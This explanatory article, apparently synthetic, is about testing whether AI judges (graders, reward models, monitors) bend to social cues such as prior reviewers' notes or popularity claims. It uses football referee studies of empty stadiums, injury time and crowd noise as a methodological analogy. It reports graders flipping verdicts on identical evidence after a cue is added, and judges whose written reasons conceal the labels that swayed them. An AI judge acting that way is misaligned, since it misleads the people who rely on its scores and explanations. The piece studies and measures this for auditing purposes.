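# Measuring whether AI judges bend to social pressure with natural experiments

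## AI judges, social cues and natural experiments

An AI judge is an AI model that gives a verdict or score on the work of a person or another AI system. Companies and researchers use AI judges to mark answers, score the responses that new models learn from, and monitor AI systems as they work. Human judges are sometimes swayed by the people around them. Football referees, a well-studied case, tend to favour the home team, and when the pandemic emptied the stadiums, researchers could measure how much of this favouritism depended on the crowd. An AI judge has no crowd around it, but it often receives text about what other people think of the item, and a growing number of experiments test whether such text changes the verdict.

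### Graders, reward models and monitors

Most AI judges are large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots. A judge is instructed to evaluate, whereas a chatbot is instructed to answer. The kinds of AI judge differ mainly in what happens to their verdicts.

A grader marks answers, essays, papers or completed tasks. People used to do this when they tested a new model, but human marking is slow and expensive. Researchers turned to automatic graders as the volume of tests grew, according to *LLM judges on trial*, a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical job. An AI agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks with software tools, has moved 200 rows of data into a new database. The grader gets the full record of what the agent did and access to the database. It runs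 a query, finds all 200 rows and passes the run. That pass goes into the agent's test score, which people rely on when choosing between agents. Other graders read two answers to the same question and pick the better one.

A reward model scores each response, and developers use the scores to train another model. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) describes a reward model as typically an LLM that outputs a single score instead of text. Suppose a chatbot in training is asked whether 3.8 or 3.11 is larger, and it answers once correctly and once wrongly. If the reward model gives the correct answer 2.1 and the wrong one −0.4, training makes answers like the correct one more likely. Training uses so many responses that nobody reads most of the scores, so the chatbot can pick up a bias from the reward model without anyone noticing.

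A monitor flags unsafe or unwanted content or behaviour. For example, a company's coding agent might work overnight on its servers while a monitor checks each command before it runs. If the agent tries to delete a backup folder unrelated to its task, the monitor returns "unsafe" and an engineer gets an alert. A miss would be much worse than a false alarm here, because the company would lose its backups, rather than an engineer losing a few minutes of sleep.

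### How social cues reach a judge

A social cue is text near the judged item that indicates what other people or models think of it, who made it, or who will be affected by the verdict. Most cues get there without anyone intending to influence the judge. Brown and colleagues point out that in deployment, a grader's prompt usually includes some context about the run, such as a note from an earlier human reviewer or a label from a cheaper model that did a first screening. Papers come with author lines, and forum posts come with vote counts. A reward model normally scores a response together with the preceding conversation, in which the user may have stated an opinion. When several models discuss a case before one of them decides, the deciding model's prompt contains the whole discussion, including the other models' verdicts.

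Experimenters write artificial versions of these cues. Lukassen and colleagues append sentences such as "90% of people believe that Assistant B is better in this question", or replace the neutral labels on two answers with the names of a famous model and a weak one. Brown and colleagues returned to the database migration and added one sentence before the task, saying that the run had already failed a pre-screening. Everything else stayed the same. The grader again confirmed all 200 rows, but this time it failed the run, scoring it 0.70 instead of 0.99.

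An AI judge's explanation is unlikely to reveal whether a social cue affected its verdict. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) labelled responses as the work of an expert, a human, an LLM or an unknown source. The labels shifted verdicts in a consistent order, with experts favoured most and unknown sources least, but the judges' written reasons hardly ever mentioned the labels. Auditors therefore have to compare verdicts to measure a cue's effect.

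### One item, two verdicts

The causal question is simple to state. Take one item, and ask what verdict the judge gives with the cue and what verdict it gives without it:

effect of the cue on the item = verdict with the cue − verdict without the cue

If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, the migration example gives 0 − 1 = −1. The average over many items is the verdict shift, the change in the share of one verdict when someone adds or removes the cue. This average can hide changes in opposite directions because they cancel out. If a cue turns 15 passes into fails and 3 fails into passes among 100 items, the share of passes falls by 12 percentage points, although 18 verdicts changed.

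For most judges, only one of the two verdicts ever exists, either the one given under social pressure or the one given without it. The statistician Paul Holland called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) gives the example of a pupil who spends a year on a new arithmetic course. The pupil cannot also spend that year on the old course, so nobody can observe what difference the new one made. Similarly, when a referee shows a yellow card for a tackle in front of 50,000 people, nobody can observe what he would have done about that tackle in silence. A researcher could show him the video a month later, but he would then be at a desk and may well remember the incident.

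Holland allows exceptions, such as a light switch. Flicking a switch shows what it does if two assumptions hold. Temporal stability means that the response does not depend on when the trial happens. Causal transience means that the first trial does not affect the second. People tend to violate causal transience because they remember earlier trials. An AI judge satisfies it fairly well because every call starts from the same stored parameters, and nothing carries over between calls unless the developer has added some form of memory. A researcher can therefore send a stored item to the same judge again with only the context changed. This is called replay, and referee studies have nothing quite like it.

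AI judges are less stable over time than they look. Providers update models, sometimes without changing the name. Many judges also choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a pass and, a minute later, a fail. A researcher who compares only two verdicts may therefore be seeing a difference due to chance. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025), which used a GPT model to imitate respondents in an economic survey, slightly overstates the case when it says that one of the biggest advantages of LLMs is that the same subject is always observable under any treatment.

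Repeating prompts helps account for chance changes in a judge's verdicts. Brown and colleagues ran the grader three times with the cue and three times without it, then compared the majority verdicts. Lukassen and colleagues sent each original prompt twice to measure how often a judge changes its verdict when the prompt stays the same. They subtracted this repeat baseline from the rate of change after a cue was added. If verdicts change on 12% of items after a cue is added and on 9% after a plain repetition, the cue can explain only about 3 percentage points.

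Even that may overstate the cue's effect, since adding a cue also adds words, and a model can react to almost any edit. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam cases and found that the model changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they only paraphrased a sentence, the answer changed in 14.1%, a statistically indistinguishable rate, so the first result is not clear evidence of gender bias. The equivalent check for social cues is to add a placebo text of similar length in the same place that gives no opinion about the item.

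### Natural experiments and difference-in-differences

With referees, researchers can't get the second verdict, so they have to compare groups of matches. Ideally, they would choose at random which matches get a crowd, so that the two groups would be alike on average in everything else, but no league would agree to this for a study. Comparing full stadiums with half-empty ones isn't enough, because big clubs draw big crowds, and their players may foul less for reasons unrelated to the crowd.

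A natural experiment is a change that the researcher did not arrange but that exposes some cases and not others, for reasons unrelated to the outcome. The last condition is the hardest to meet, and not everybody insists on it. In *Using natural experiments to evaluate population health and health system interventions*, Craig, Campbell and colleagues (2025) accept any event outside the researcher's control that divides a population into exposed and unexposed groups. They find "as-if randomised" hard to define precisely and treat it as one end of a spectrum. A case's position on that spectrum greatly affects how far to believe its result. In a study of crowds and yellow cards, for example, a ground emptied to stop a virus gives stronger evidence than one emptied because fans rioted after a bad decision, since the reason for the second closure is closely related to the cards.

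One of Craig and colleagues' examples shows the usual way to analyse such an event. Scotland introduced a minimum price for alcohol in 2018, and England had no such policy, so the evaluators compared the trend in deaths in Scotland with the trend in England. Comparing Scottish deaths before and after 2018 would have mixed the policy's effect with the effects of everything else that happened in those years, and comparing the two countries only after 2018 would have mixed it with the effects of every lasting difference between them.

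This is difference-in-differences, the change over time in an exposed group minus the change over the same time in an unexposed group. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2025), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, trace it to the 1840s and to Ignaz Semmelweis, and call it the most common research design for estimating causal effects in the social sciences. The formula needs four averages, and *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (2026), a collection of real research problems for testing AI systems, writes it out in essentially this form:

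effect = (exposed after − exposed before) − (unexposed after − unexposed before)

The subtraction gives the right answer only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the exposure. This assumption, called parallel trends, allows the groups to start at different levels. The exposure must also have no effect before it begins, a condition Baker and colleagues call no anticipation. Otherwise, the "before" figures already include some of its effect.

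Here is an invented football example, in yellow cards per team per match.

| | With crowd | Without crowd | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home teams | 1.8 | 1.9 | +0.1 |
| Away teams | 2.2 | 1.9 | −0.3 |
| Gap (away minus home) | 0.4 | 0.0 | −0.4 |

Home teams get 0.1 more cards and away teams get 0.3 fewer, so the difference between the changes is 0.1 − (−0.3) = 0.4. This closes the 0.4-card gap that had favored home teams.

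Unlike the Scottish case, where England carried on as before, this comparison has no strictly unexposed group, because both teams in an empty stadium have lost the crowd. The 0.4 is therefore the crowd's effect on the *gap* between home and away teams. We can't tell from the figures how much of it came from harsher treatment of home teams and how much from milder treatment of visitors. Suppose referees everywhere had become more lenient that summer, by 0.1 cards for each team. The empty stadiums would then account for a change of +0.2 cards for home teams and −0.2 for away teams, and the difference would still be 0.4, because a change shared by both teams cancels out.

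The comparison does not cancel out a trend that affects only one side. If away teams were already learning to tackle more cleanly, and this alone would have reduced their cards by 0.2 a match, then only 0.2 of the 0.4 fall in the gap is due to the crowd. Researchers can check whether the gap was steady in earlier seasons. If it was, parallel trends becomes more plausible, though nothing can prove it, because the season in question happened only once. Even if the full 0.4 were due to the crowd, it would not show whether the referees or the players had changed their behavior.

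Replaying an AI judge's decisions may be less trouble than using a natural experiment, but it requires the original items and a judge that still runs. Providers retire models and platforms do not always keep the prompts, so a log of past verdicts may be all that is left. A researcher with only that log is much closer to the position of the football economist.

### Evidence or pressure

A verdict shift may be justified even if it is well above the repeat baseline and above the effect of a placebo text. An earlier reviewer's note might be correct, and a judge that ignored every such note would discard information.

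In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), Deutsch and Gerard distinguished two kinds of influence that earlier studies had lumped together as "group" influence. Informational influence is influence to accept what others say as evidence about reality, while normative influence is pressure to conform to what others expect. They noted that the two commonly occur together but that either can occur alone. For example, a person may express agreement without believing it, or may learn something from an opponent he has no wish to please.

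Deutsch and Gerard's experiment shows how to separate the two kinds of influence. Students had to say which of three lines matched a given line, an easy task, after seeing the supposed answers of three other participants. On 12 of every 18 judgments, those answers were unanimous and plainly wrong. In one version, the students sat behind partitions, pressed buttons and saw the others' choices as lights on a panel. They followed the false majority into an average of 5.92 errors, out of a possible 24. A second version used the same partitions and lights, but the experimenters told the students that they formed a group, that every member's mistakes counted against it, and that the best groups would win theatre tickets. The average rose to 12.47. The lights were no better evidence about the lines than before, so Deutsch and Gerard attributed the increase to normative influence. Seven of the 15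 students in the group version mentioned, unprompted, a sense of obligation to the others.

The 5.92 errors are also notable because people who judge such lines alone make hardly any. The two psychologists read these errors as largely informational: when three other people disagree, students may doubt their own eyes. This reading is reasonable but not certain, since they admitted that some students had not understood that their answers were anonymous. They also compared the process to learning that a trusted measuring instrument disagrees with one's own estimate, which can change a person's mind but which few people would call pressure to conform.

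LLMs do not experience social approval or embarrassment in the human sense (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026, *Who Do LLMs Trust?*), so apparent conformity must have another source, such as rules of thumb picked up in training or a tendency to follow whatever the prompt seems to ask for. "Social pressure" on an AI judge therefore describes only observed behaviour, in which the verdict moves towards the view that the cue attributes to other people or models by more than the information in the cue would justify.

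It is hard to determine how much the information should change a model's answer. Bajaj and Tiganj told models, for instance, that nine experts had all answered "no" to a question, but made the experts right only half the time, at random. The experts' answers were therefore worthless as evidence across the whole experiment. That cannot be inferred from a single prompt, though, and nine real experts who all agreed would usually be worth listening to. A model that adopts their wrong answer may be doing what a sensible person would do if given the same sentence and told nothing else about its source.

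## What empty stadiums showed about referees

When 40,000 people shout for a foul, the noise may be useful evidence, since some of them had a better view of the tackle than the referee. It is also pressure from people who want one answer. An empty stadium removes both the evidence and the pressure, so it shows their combined effect on the referee but can't separate them. Most studies measure that effect with yellow cards, the cautions that referees give for bad fouls, time-wasting and dissent. With a crowd present, visiting teams get more yellow cards than home teams.

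### Closures before the pandemic

In February 2007, supporters of two Sicilian clubs fought each other and the police in Catania, and a police officer died. The Italian government responded by enforcing a stadium safety law that most clubs had ignored since 2005, and clubs whose grounds fell short had to play at home without spectators. Pettersson-Lidbom and Priks (2007), in *Behavior under Social Pressure*, compared 21 of these matches with about 560 others from the same season in Italy's top two divisions. Their regression has one row for each team in each match:

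cards = α + θ × Home + λ × Empty + β × (Home × Empty) + error

Home equals 1 for the home team and 0 for the visitors, and Empty equals 1 if there were no spectators. In front of a crowd, visitors get α cards on average and home teams get α + θ. When the stands are empty, the visitors' average changes by λ. The main coefficient is β, the difference-in-differences, which is the change for home teams minus the change for visitors.

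Visitors' cards fell from 2.84 to 1.71 per match and home teams' cards from 2.45 to 1.95, so β = −0.50 − (−1.13) = 0.63. Twenty-one matches give only a rough estimate, and the 95% confidence interval runs from almost 0 to about 1.2. When Pettersson-Lidbom and Priks controlled for each referee's and each team's usual level of cards (fixed effects), β barely changed, at 0.61, but it was no longer statistically significant. The result for fouls was firmer. Without a crowd, referees called 1.2 more fouls per match against home teams and 2.8 fewer against visitors, and this difference survived the same controls.

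Reade, Schreyer and Singleton (2022), in *Eliminating supportive crowds reduces referee bias*, looked for more such matches and found 160 between 2002 and the spring of 2020, among 33,796 matches in Italian, French and European competitions. Many of the closures were punishments for racist abuse, violence or corruption, so these were not typical matches. For comparison, they searched for other matches between the same two teams at the same ground within two calendar years. They found 183 comparison matches, with at least one for 97 of the closed matches.

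They then worked in two steps. Using the full set of matches, they predicted each team's cards from the strength of both teams, the season and the referee. For the 280 selected matches, they fitted

actual cards = α + λ × ClosedDoors + β × predicted cards + error

so that λ measures the change in cards beyond what these teams and this referee would lead one to expect. (They used this form for the gap between the teams and a version suited to counts for each team's own cards.)

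Visitors got about 20% fewer yellow cards behind closed doors, a result that held in every version of the analysis. Their raw average fell from 2.28 to 1.90 per match. Home teams' cards did not change significantly. The crowd's effect on the gap between home and away teams' cards is less certain, because a significant change for one team and a non-significant change for the other do not establish a significant difference between the two changes. When Reade and colleagues tested the gap directly, it narrowed by 0.35 cards in their main version, which is significant only at the 10% level, and by 0.23 when they gave each pairing of teams its own usual level, which is not significant.

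Reade and colleagues' data also include the Italian stadium closures of 2006/07. In their appendix, they compare only those matches with others between the same teams, and find that visitors got about 25% fewer cards behind closed doors and home teams 3% fewer. The half-card drop for home teams in the earlier Italian study was therefore probably due more to which teams were playing than to the missing crowd.

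### The 2020 matches

The pandemic produced far more data. Bryson, Dolton and colleagues (2021), in *Causal effects of an absent crowd on performances and refereeing decisions*, used 6,481 matches from the 2019/20 season, 1,498 of them without spectators, in 23 leagues and 17 countries. They compared matches within that one season, because rules and instructions to referees tend to change between seasons. Their equation is

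outcome = β₁ × ClosedDoors + β₂ × Attendance + home team + away team + referee + error

where the last three named terms are fixed effects. Visitors got 0.22 fewer yellow cards behind closed doors and home teams got 0.10 more, although the increase for home teams is significant only at the 10% level. The gap narrowed by 0.32 cards, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.18 to 0.46. This is much more precise than anything from before the pandemic. The estimate shrinks to 0.24 if every country counts equally and grows to 0.42 if only weekend matches count. In six countries where some small crowds came back that summer, there was no significant effect on the gap, perhaps because referees there were used to small crowds anyway.

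Leitner and Richlan (2021), in *No Fans–No Pressure*, compared 641 matches that eight top European leagues played after the restart with 645 matches from the same rounds of the previous season. They tested whether the totals per round differed, without running a regression. Their contribution was to record why the referee had shown each card. Yellow cards for fouls rose by 26% for home teams and by only 3% for visitors. The increase appeared whether the home team was ahead, behind or level at the time, which matters because home teams were also losing more often than before, and a losing team may tackle more desperately.

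### Fewer cards for visitors or more for home teams?

These results seem to conflict. In the main analyses by Reade and colleagues and Bryson and colleagues, the clearest change is that visitors got fewer cards, which suggests that crowds make referees too hard on visitors. Leitner and Richlan found more cards for home teams and concluded that crowds make referees too soft on them. The conflict mostly disappears when the changes stand side by side, in yellow cards per match:

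| Comparison | Home teams | Visitors | Gap narrowed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pettersson-Lidbom and Priks, 2006/07 | −0.50 | −1.13 | 0.63 |
| Reade and colleagues, raw averages | −0.01 | −0.38 | 0.37 |
| Bryson and colleagues, within 2019/20 | +0.10 | −0.22 | 0.32 |
| Bryson and colleagues, allowing for time of year | +0.22 | −0.11 | 0.33 |
| Leitner and Richlan, all yellow cards | +0.24 | −0.11 | 0.35 |
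| Leitner and Richlan, cards for fouls only | +0.38 | +0.05 | 0.33 |

The last two rows convert published totals and percentages into cards per match. The last column stays close to a third of a card in every study except the small Italian one, whose wide interval includes that value. The other two columns rise and fall together.

The two rows from Bryson and colleagues show why. Their main analysis compares the summer of 2020 with the preceding autumn and winter. If all teams normally get fewer cards late in the season, this comparison overstates the fall for visitors and understates the rise for home teams. The other version adds four earlier seasons and subtracts the usual late-season change, which raises both figures by more than 0.1. Leitner and Richlan also compared the same months across seasons, and they too found the larger change among home teams.

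However, the match between those rows is partly luck. Bryson and colleagues' equation has a separate term for attendance, so their figures leave out some of the effect of losing a crowd. Adding that part back for an average crowd of 13,500 would lower all four of their figures by 0.05 to 0.12 cards. The gap would still narrow by 0.32 to 0.38.

Which cards are counted matters in the same way. In the matches that Leitner and Richlan studied, cards for unsporting behaviour fell by more than half for both teams. Leaving these cards out raises the figures for both home and visiting teams but barely changes the gap between them.

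Comparing the two teams within a match controls for the referee, the pitch, the weather and the importance of the occasion, because both teams share them. Separate figures for home teams and visitors depend much more on the choice of baseline. For example, *During and after COVID-19* (Schank, Voigt and Orthey, 2024), a survey of studies of the Bundesliga, the top German division, lists one study that found fewer cards for visitors and another that found more for home teams, although both used the same few weeks of closed-door football. The evidence supports a crowd effect of about a third of a card on the gap in cards between the teams, but it does not settle which team was treated unfairly.

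### Referees or players?

If visiting teams foul less without a crowd, even a fair referee will probably give them fewer cards, so researchers often divide cards by fouls. According to *Does the Video Assistant Referee (VAR) mitigate referee bias on professional football?* (2023), this ratio is the main way to identify bias in the number of cards.

Reade and colleagues found that visitors got 0.045 fewer yellow cards per foul behind closed doors, or one fewer for every 22 fouls. Visitors committed the same number of fouls, which suggests that the referees changed their behavior. The result is less certain because data on fouls were available for only 35 of the matched closed-door games. When the researchers applied their simpler one-step method to a larger sample of about 13,000 matches, 65 of them behind closed doors, the gap between visitors and home teams in yellow cards per foul barely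 changed. They suspect that such comparisons understate the effect because many of the matches were years apart.

Dividing cards by fouls also has a more basic weakness, because the referee decides what counts as a foul. Suppose he calls 20 fouls on the visitors in front of a crowd and gives them two cards, a rate of 0.10. Without the crowd, he lets five of those fouls go, all too trivial to have brought a card. The visitors still get two cards, but for 15 fouls, so the rate rises to 0.13 and he looks stricter even though he has become more lenient towards them.

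The Italian matches of 2007 show that this is a practical concern. In the figures from Pettersson-Lidbom and Priks, average cards divided by average fouls fell by nearly the same amount for both teams, about 30% for visitors and 25% for home teams. The teams differed mostly in how many fouls the referee called, so a study that looked only at cards per foul would have found little bias.

It is harder to tell whether the referees or the players caused that change in fouls. Pettersson-Lidbom and Priks ran a kind of placebo test, repeating the regression for six things that players mostly control: shots on target, shots off target, tackles, tackle success rate, passing accuracy and possession. If the crowd had changed how home and away teams played relative to each other, β should have differed from zero for some of these. It did not differ significantly from zero for any of them, which Pettersson-Lidbom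 and Priks took as strong evidence that the referees had changed.

The test is weaker than they suggest. Four of the six measures were available only for the top division, which had only seven of the 21 matches. For tackles, the most relevant measure, the estimate was 2.8 more per match for home teams relative to visitors, with a 95% interval from about −6 to +12. Teams usually made about 20 tackles a match, so the data cannot rule out a change of more than half, which would be enough to explain the fouls.

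Larger samples help somewhat. In the 2020 matches that Leitner and Richlan analysed, home teams committed 3.7% more fouls than a year earlier, but their yellow cards for fouls rose by 26%, so their cards per foul went up by about 22%, compared with 2% for visitors. According to Bryson and colleagues, Endrich and Gesche's study of German matches found one extra foul per match against home teams relative to visitors. Each foul usually added about 0.1 yellow cards, but the gap in yellow cards between home and visiting teams narrowed by almost half a card, so the extra foul can explain only around a fifth of that change.

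The severity of the fouls remains a possible explanation, because none of these data sets records how dangerous a tackle was. A home team that fouled only slightly more often might have fouled much harder. Leitner and Richlan write that home players may defend their "territory" more aggressively when they lack support, although their own earlier work found about 20% fewer heated incidents between players, coaches and referees in empty stadiums. Laboratory studies with recorded crowd noise can hold the tackle constant, unlike match data.

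Some researchers doubt that referees changed at all. *The impact of crowd effects on home advantage of football matches*, a systematic review from 2023, reports several studies in which referees treated visitors better without a crowd. It also cites a study of three Bundesliga seasons by Fischer and Haucap, who found no evidence that decisions became fairer, and suggests that the small sample and differences between leagues may explain this. Another possible explanation is that referees didn't change. Schank and colleagues list Fischer and Haucap among those who found that home teams committed more fouls and got more cards, and the extra cards may simply have followed from the extra fouls. The study included only nine rounds of closed-door matches, all in one league, so it can hardly settle the question.

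### Cards and match results

Match results are weak evidence about how referees behave. Referees could give out cards more fairly without changing who wins, because a third of a yellow card per match is a small penalty and most players who get a yellow card stay on the pitch. Home teams might also win less often without a crowd because their players are less motivated, even if the referee treats both teams exactly as before.

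Reade and colleagues found that, before the pandemic, home teams won 46% of matches with a crowd and 36% of those behind closed doors. Much of this difference came from which teams played in the closed matches. After their adjustments, the home team's average margin was 0.13 goals lower behind closed doors, with a 95% interval from 0.41 lower to 0.15 higher. Home teams in their data normally outscore visitors by 0.40 goals, so the result is compatible with the crowd accounting for all of the home advantage or none of it.

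The 2020 studies disagree much more about match results than about cards. Bryson and colleagues found that the home team's chance of winning fell by 2.6 percentage points within the season, which was not statistically significant. When they adjusted for the time of year, they found a significant fall of 8.7 points. Leitner and Richlan found that home wins fell from 48.1% to 39.8% of matches. *Animal spirits in the beautiful game* (Cueva, 2020), which covers 41 leagues in 30 countries, reports that home advantage fell by about half.

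Some of this disagreement comes from older trends. Reade and colleagues plotted results from 30 European leagues over ten seasons and found that home advantage was shrinking from 2017/18 onwards, so anyone comparing with earlier seasons can mistake part of that decline for an effect of the empty stands. The gap in yellow cards showed a clearer break in 2020. But the trend cannot explain the 8.7-point estimate, because that version compares each team with itself within a season. Bryson and colleagues warn against reading too much into that estimate because leagues and rules change between seasons. A more specific problem is that the late-season pattern of ordinary years, when most leagues finish in May, may not apply to a season that ended in July. Home advantage in results probably fell, but nobody has established by how much.

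Home advantage may not have stayed low without crowds. Schank and colleagues studied 2,446 Bundesliga matches over eight seasons. In the last nine rounds of 2019/20, played in empty stadiums, the home team's chance of winning fell by 13 percentage points, and visitors won more often than home teams. Stadiums remained closed for almost all of the next season, yet home advantage returned nearly to its 2018/19 level. Schank and colleagues think that teams got used to playing without spectators. They also raise the possibility that crowds had never contributed much to home advantage and that the drop in spring 2020 was a general effect of the lockdown.

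Their study measures goals and wins, so it doesn't show whether the referees' behaviour also went back to normal. Bryson and colleagues had checked for habituation by accounting for the number of closed-door matches each team and referee had already had, and this made no difference to cards or results. But their data end with the summer of 2020. In Germany, for instance, each stadium had hosted only four or five matches without a crowd by then, which may be too few for anyone to get used to the silence.

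### What else changed

The summer of 2020 was unusual in other ways. Players returned after a break of about two months. Many leagues allowed five substitutions instead of three, squeezed the remaining fixtures into a few weeks and played into the summer heat. Players might also have avoided close contact for fear of infection, and referees might have become more protective.

Most of these changes applied to both teams, so they shouldn't affect the gap in cards. Changes that affected one side more could bias the comparison. Reade and colleagues point out that a crowded schedule could make travel more tiring, which would put visitors at a disadvantage. Tired players tend to tackle late, so this would more likely hide a crowd effect than create one. The effect of the new substitution rule is harder to judge. It could have changed the pattern of fouls if home teams had stronger reserves or used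 them differently, and none of these studies measured that.

Bryson and colleagues argue that the length of the break and the substitution rules varied between countries, and that the loss of the crowd was the only change common to all 17. That makes any single rule an unlikely explanation for the whole effect, but it does not rule out changes that came everywhere at the same time as the empty stadiums, such as the players' fear of the virus. Schank and colleagues added temperature, rain, humidity, new coaches and European fixtures to their model of match results, and the drop in home advantage remained. Leitner and Richlan could not control for the strength of the teams, because the same rounds of two seasons contain different pairings. They do rule out video referees, which many leagues had recently introduced, as an explanation, because video referees cannot overturn a yellow card for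 a foul.

Reade and colleagues avoided the pandemic's side effects by leaving out matches after March 2020, but many of their closures followed crowd trouble, which may itself affect the match. The players may behave unusually well after a scandal, or the league may send a more experienced referee who is harder to intimidate. Comparing the same pairings and allowing for each referee's usual habits corrects for some of this, but not for a change in mood that lasts only for the weeks after the trouble. The fans of such clubs may also be louder than most, in which case removing them would have a larger effect than removing an ordinary crowd. Reade and colleagues are somewhat reassured by the 2020 matches, where the stadiums emptied for reasons unrelated to the fans and the gap also narrowed by about a third of a card.

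The 2007 closures were better in this respect, since they mostly depended on whether a stadium met safety standards rather than on how the club's own fans had behaved. Pettersson-Lidbom and Priks left out Catania's home matches, because the riot had happened there, and report that including them would not have changed the overall result. One of the remaining 21 matches was closed to spectators as punishment for earlier trouble involving Napoli fans. Ten others took place eight or nine days after the police officer's death, when players and referees all over Italy may have been more subdued than usual. That could have reduced cards for both teams, but it would explain the difference between them only if visitors calmed down more than home players did.

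The pre-pandemic closures and the 2020 matches have different weaknesses. Crowd trouble could explain only the 2007 results and five substitutions only the 2020 results, so it would take two unrelated errors to produce the same narrowing of the gap in both. The one rival explanation that fits every period is that players reacted to the silence, and these studies tested it least well.

Evidence from South Korea gives that explanation some weight. In July 2021, a wave of infections closed the grounds of five clubs in and around Seoul to spectators, while seven clubs elsewhere could still admit some home fans. *Asymmetric effects of spectator presence on home and away team performance* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) covers 162 matches from the point of view of the five Seoul-area clubs. These clubs averaged 2.13 yellow cards per away match with a crowd and 1.50 without one, compared with 1.52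 and 1.63 at home. The direction agrees with the European studies, but the difference in away cards was not significant, and only 12 of the away matches had no spectators. The players also performed differently. At home, the five clubs averaged 6.0 shots on target per match with fans present and 4.4 without, even though the crowds averaged fewer than 2,000 people.

Seoul-area grounds were closed to spectators while others stayed open in the same season, under the same rules. These matches would suit a difference-in-differences analysis comparing the two groups of grounds before and after the closure, but Lee and colleagues compared simple group averages. All 12 away matches without spectators were at other grounds in the Seoul area, so the visiting teams also avoided a long journey.

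## Other designs used on referees

Closed-door matches can't fully separate the referee's reaction from the players', so researchers have also studied decisions that players barely influence, shown different referees the same tackles, and compared matches at the same venue with different crowds. Some have studied another audience, the people who check officials' decisions.

### Injury time in close matches

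A match lasts 90 minutes plus the injury time that the referee adds for treatment of injured players, substitutions and time-wasting. The rules leave the amount to him. If the home team is one goal behind, its supporters want as much as possible, and if it is one goal ahead, they want him to blow the whistle. Garicano, Palacios-Huerta and Prendergast (2005), in *Favoritism Under Social Pressure*, compared these two situations in two seasons of Spanish football:

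bias = injury time when the home team trails by one goal − injury time when it leads by one goal

The bias came to about 113 seconds. Using only one-goal margins matters because referees are less exact in one-sided matches. *Additional time error in association football is associated with interruption type* (2026) found that Bundesliga referees added too little time, by an average of 3 minutes 16 seconds when the margin was more than one goal and 1 minute 18 seconds in other matches.

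The comparison assumes that play stops for equally long whichever team is ahead. Referees decide how much time to add, so a well-behaved home team does not create this bias as it could create a gap in cards. But a visiting team that is ahead may waste time at throw-ins, perhaps more than a home team would in front of its own fans, and a fair referee would then add more time when the home team is behind.

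Dohmen (2005), in *Social Pressure Influences Decisions of Individuals*, used data on 3,519 Bundesliga matches from 12 seasons. His main comparison covered the 1,166 matches with a one-goal margin after 90 minutes, and the bias was 21 seconds. It stayed at that level when he controlled for treatments on the pitch, substitutions, fouls, cards, the teams and the referee. At the end of the first half it was only about 7 seconds. This fits crowd pressure, since being a goal behind matters less at half-time, but teams also have less reason to waste time in the first half. Riedl, Strauss and colleagues, in *Finale furioso*, put the Bundesliga bias at 18 seconds for 2000/01 to 2010/11, after testing alternative explanations that earlier work had left open.

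A count of stoppages misses the time lost when a goalkeeper takes half a minute over each goal kick. In *Favoritism under multiple sources of social pressure*, Békés, Borza and Fleck (2024) therefore estimated how long the ball was out of play from the gaps between recorded events. The estimate was about 21 minutes in an average second half. Their data cover ten seasons of the top English, Spanish, Italian, German and French leagues, with 6,667 matches in the one-goal comparison. The raw bias was 12.4 seconds, and 13.4 seconds after they allowed for lost time and other differences, so time-wasting seems to explain none of it.

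Some of these matches took place in empty stadiums during the pandemic, and the bias in those matches was only 1 second smaller. Békés and colleagues conclude that they can rule out the crowd as its cause, which is too strong. Their best estimate is that the crowd accounts for almost none of the 14-second bias, but the 95% interval for the change runs from about 11 seconds smaller to 9 seconds larger, so the crowd could still account for most of it.

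Dohmen also studied penalties, which matter far more than a few seconds. Analysts at a data company had reviewed each incident on video and classed a penalty as justified, unjustified or, if they disagreed, disputable. Referees awarded penalties for 28.7% of home teams' disputable claims and 20.3% of visitors'. Home teams had no advantage when a penalty was unjustified (10.7% against 13.0%). They did somewhat better when it was justified (70.4% against 64.2%), but that difference is weak statistically. A referee who favours the home team mostly when the call could go either way would produce roughly this pattern. The pattern could also arise if home teams' disputable claims were slightly better than visitors', which a three-way classification can't detect.

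### The same tackles with and without noise

In *The influence of crowd noise and experience upon refereeing decisions in football*, Nevill, Balmer and Williams (2002) showed 40 qualified English referees 47 challenges from Liverpool's home match against Leicester City in the Premier League. They randomly assigned 22 referees to hear the crowd and 18 to watch in silence. The tape stopped after each challenge, just before the match referee's decision was visible, and the participants had six seconds to write down their own. The table gives the average number of decisions per referee.

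| Decision | With crowd noise | In silence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foul by a home player | 12.5 | 14.8 | −2.3 |
| Foul by a visiting player | 9.9 | 9.3 | +0.6 |
| No foul | 17.2 | 19.2 | −2.0 |
| Uncertain | 7.4 | 3.7 | +3.7 |

Referees who heard the crowd called 15.5% fewer fouls against Liverpool, the home team, than referees who watched in silence, but about as many against Leicester. The largest change was in the number of "uncertain" answers, which doubled. In a real match an uncertain referee lets play go on, so the noise helped the home team mainly by making referees hesitate to penalise it.

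Both groups saw identical tackles, so the players' behaviour can't explain the difference. But the design relies on random assignment having produced two groups that were about equally strict to begin with, and with only 40 people it may not have. Individual referees differed a lot, as no challenge got the same verdict from all 40, and the statistical model adjusted for their years of experience but not for other differences in strictness. The fall in home fouls only just reached significance (test statistic 3.875, threshold 3.841) and might easily have fallen short with a second group of referees, though the doubling of uncertain answers is a much firmer result.

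The comparison with silence also leaves open which feature of the noise mattered. Any loud sound might unsettle a referee, and Nevill and colleagues had no condition with noise that favoured neither team, which would have been the equivalent of placebo text for an AI judge. General distraction would not obviously make referees spare only the home team, but it is hard to be sure from a single match. Nevill and colleagues also suggest that part of the effect could come from leniency towards star players.

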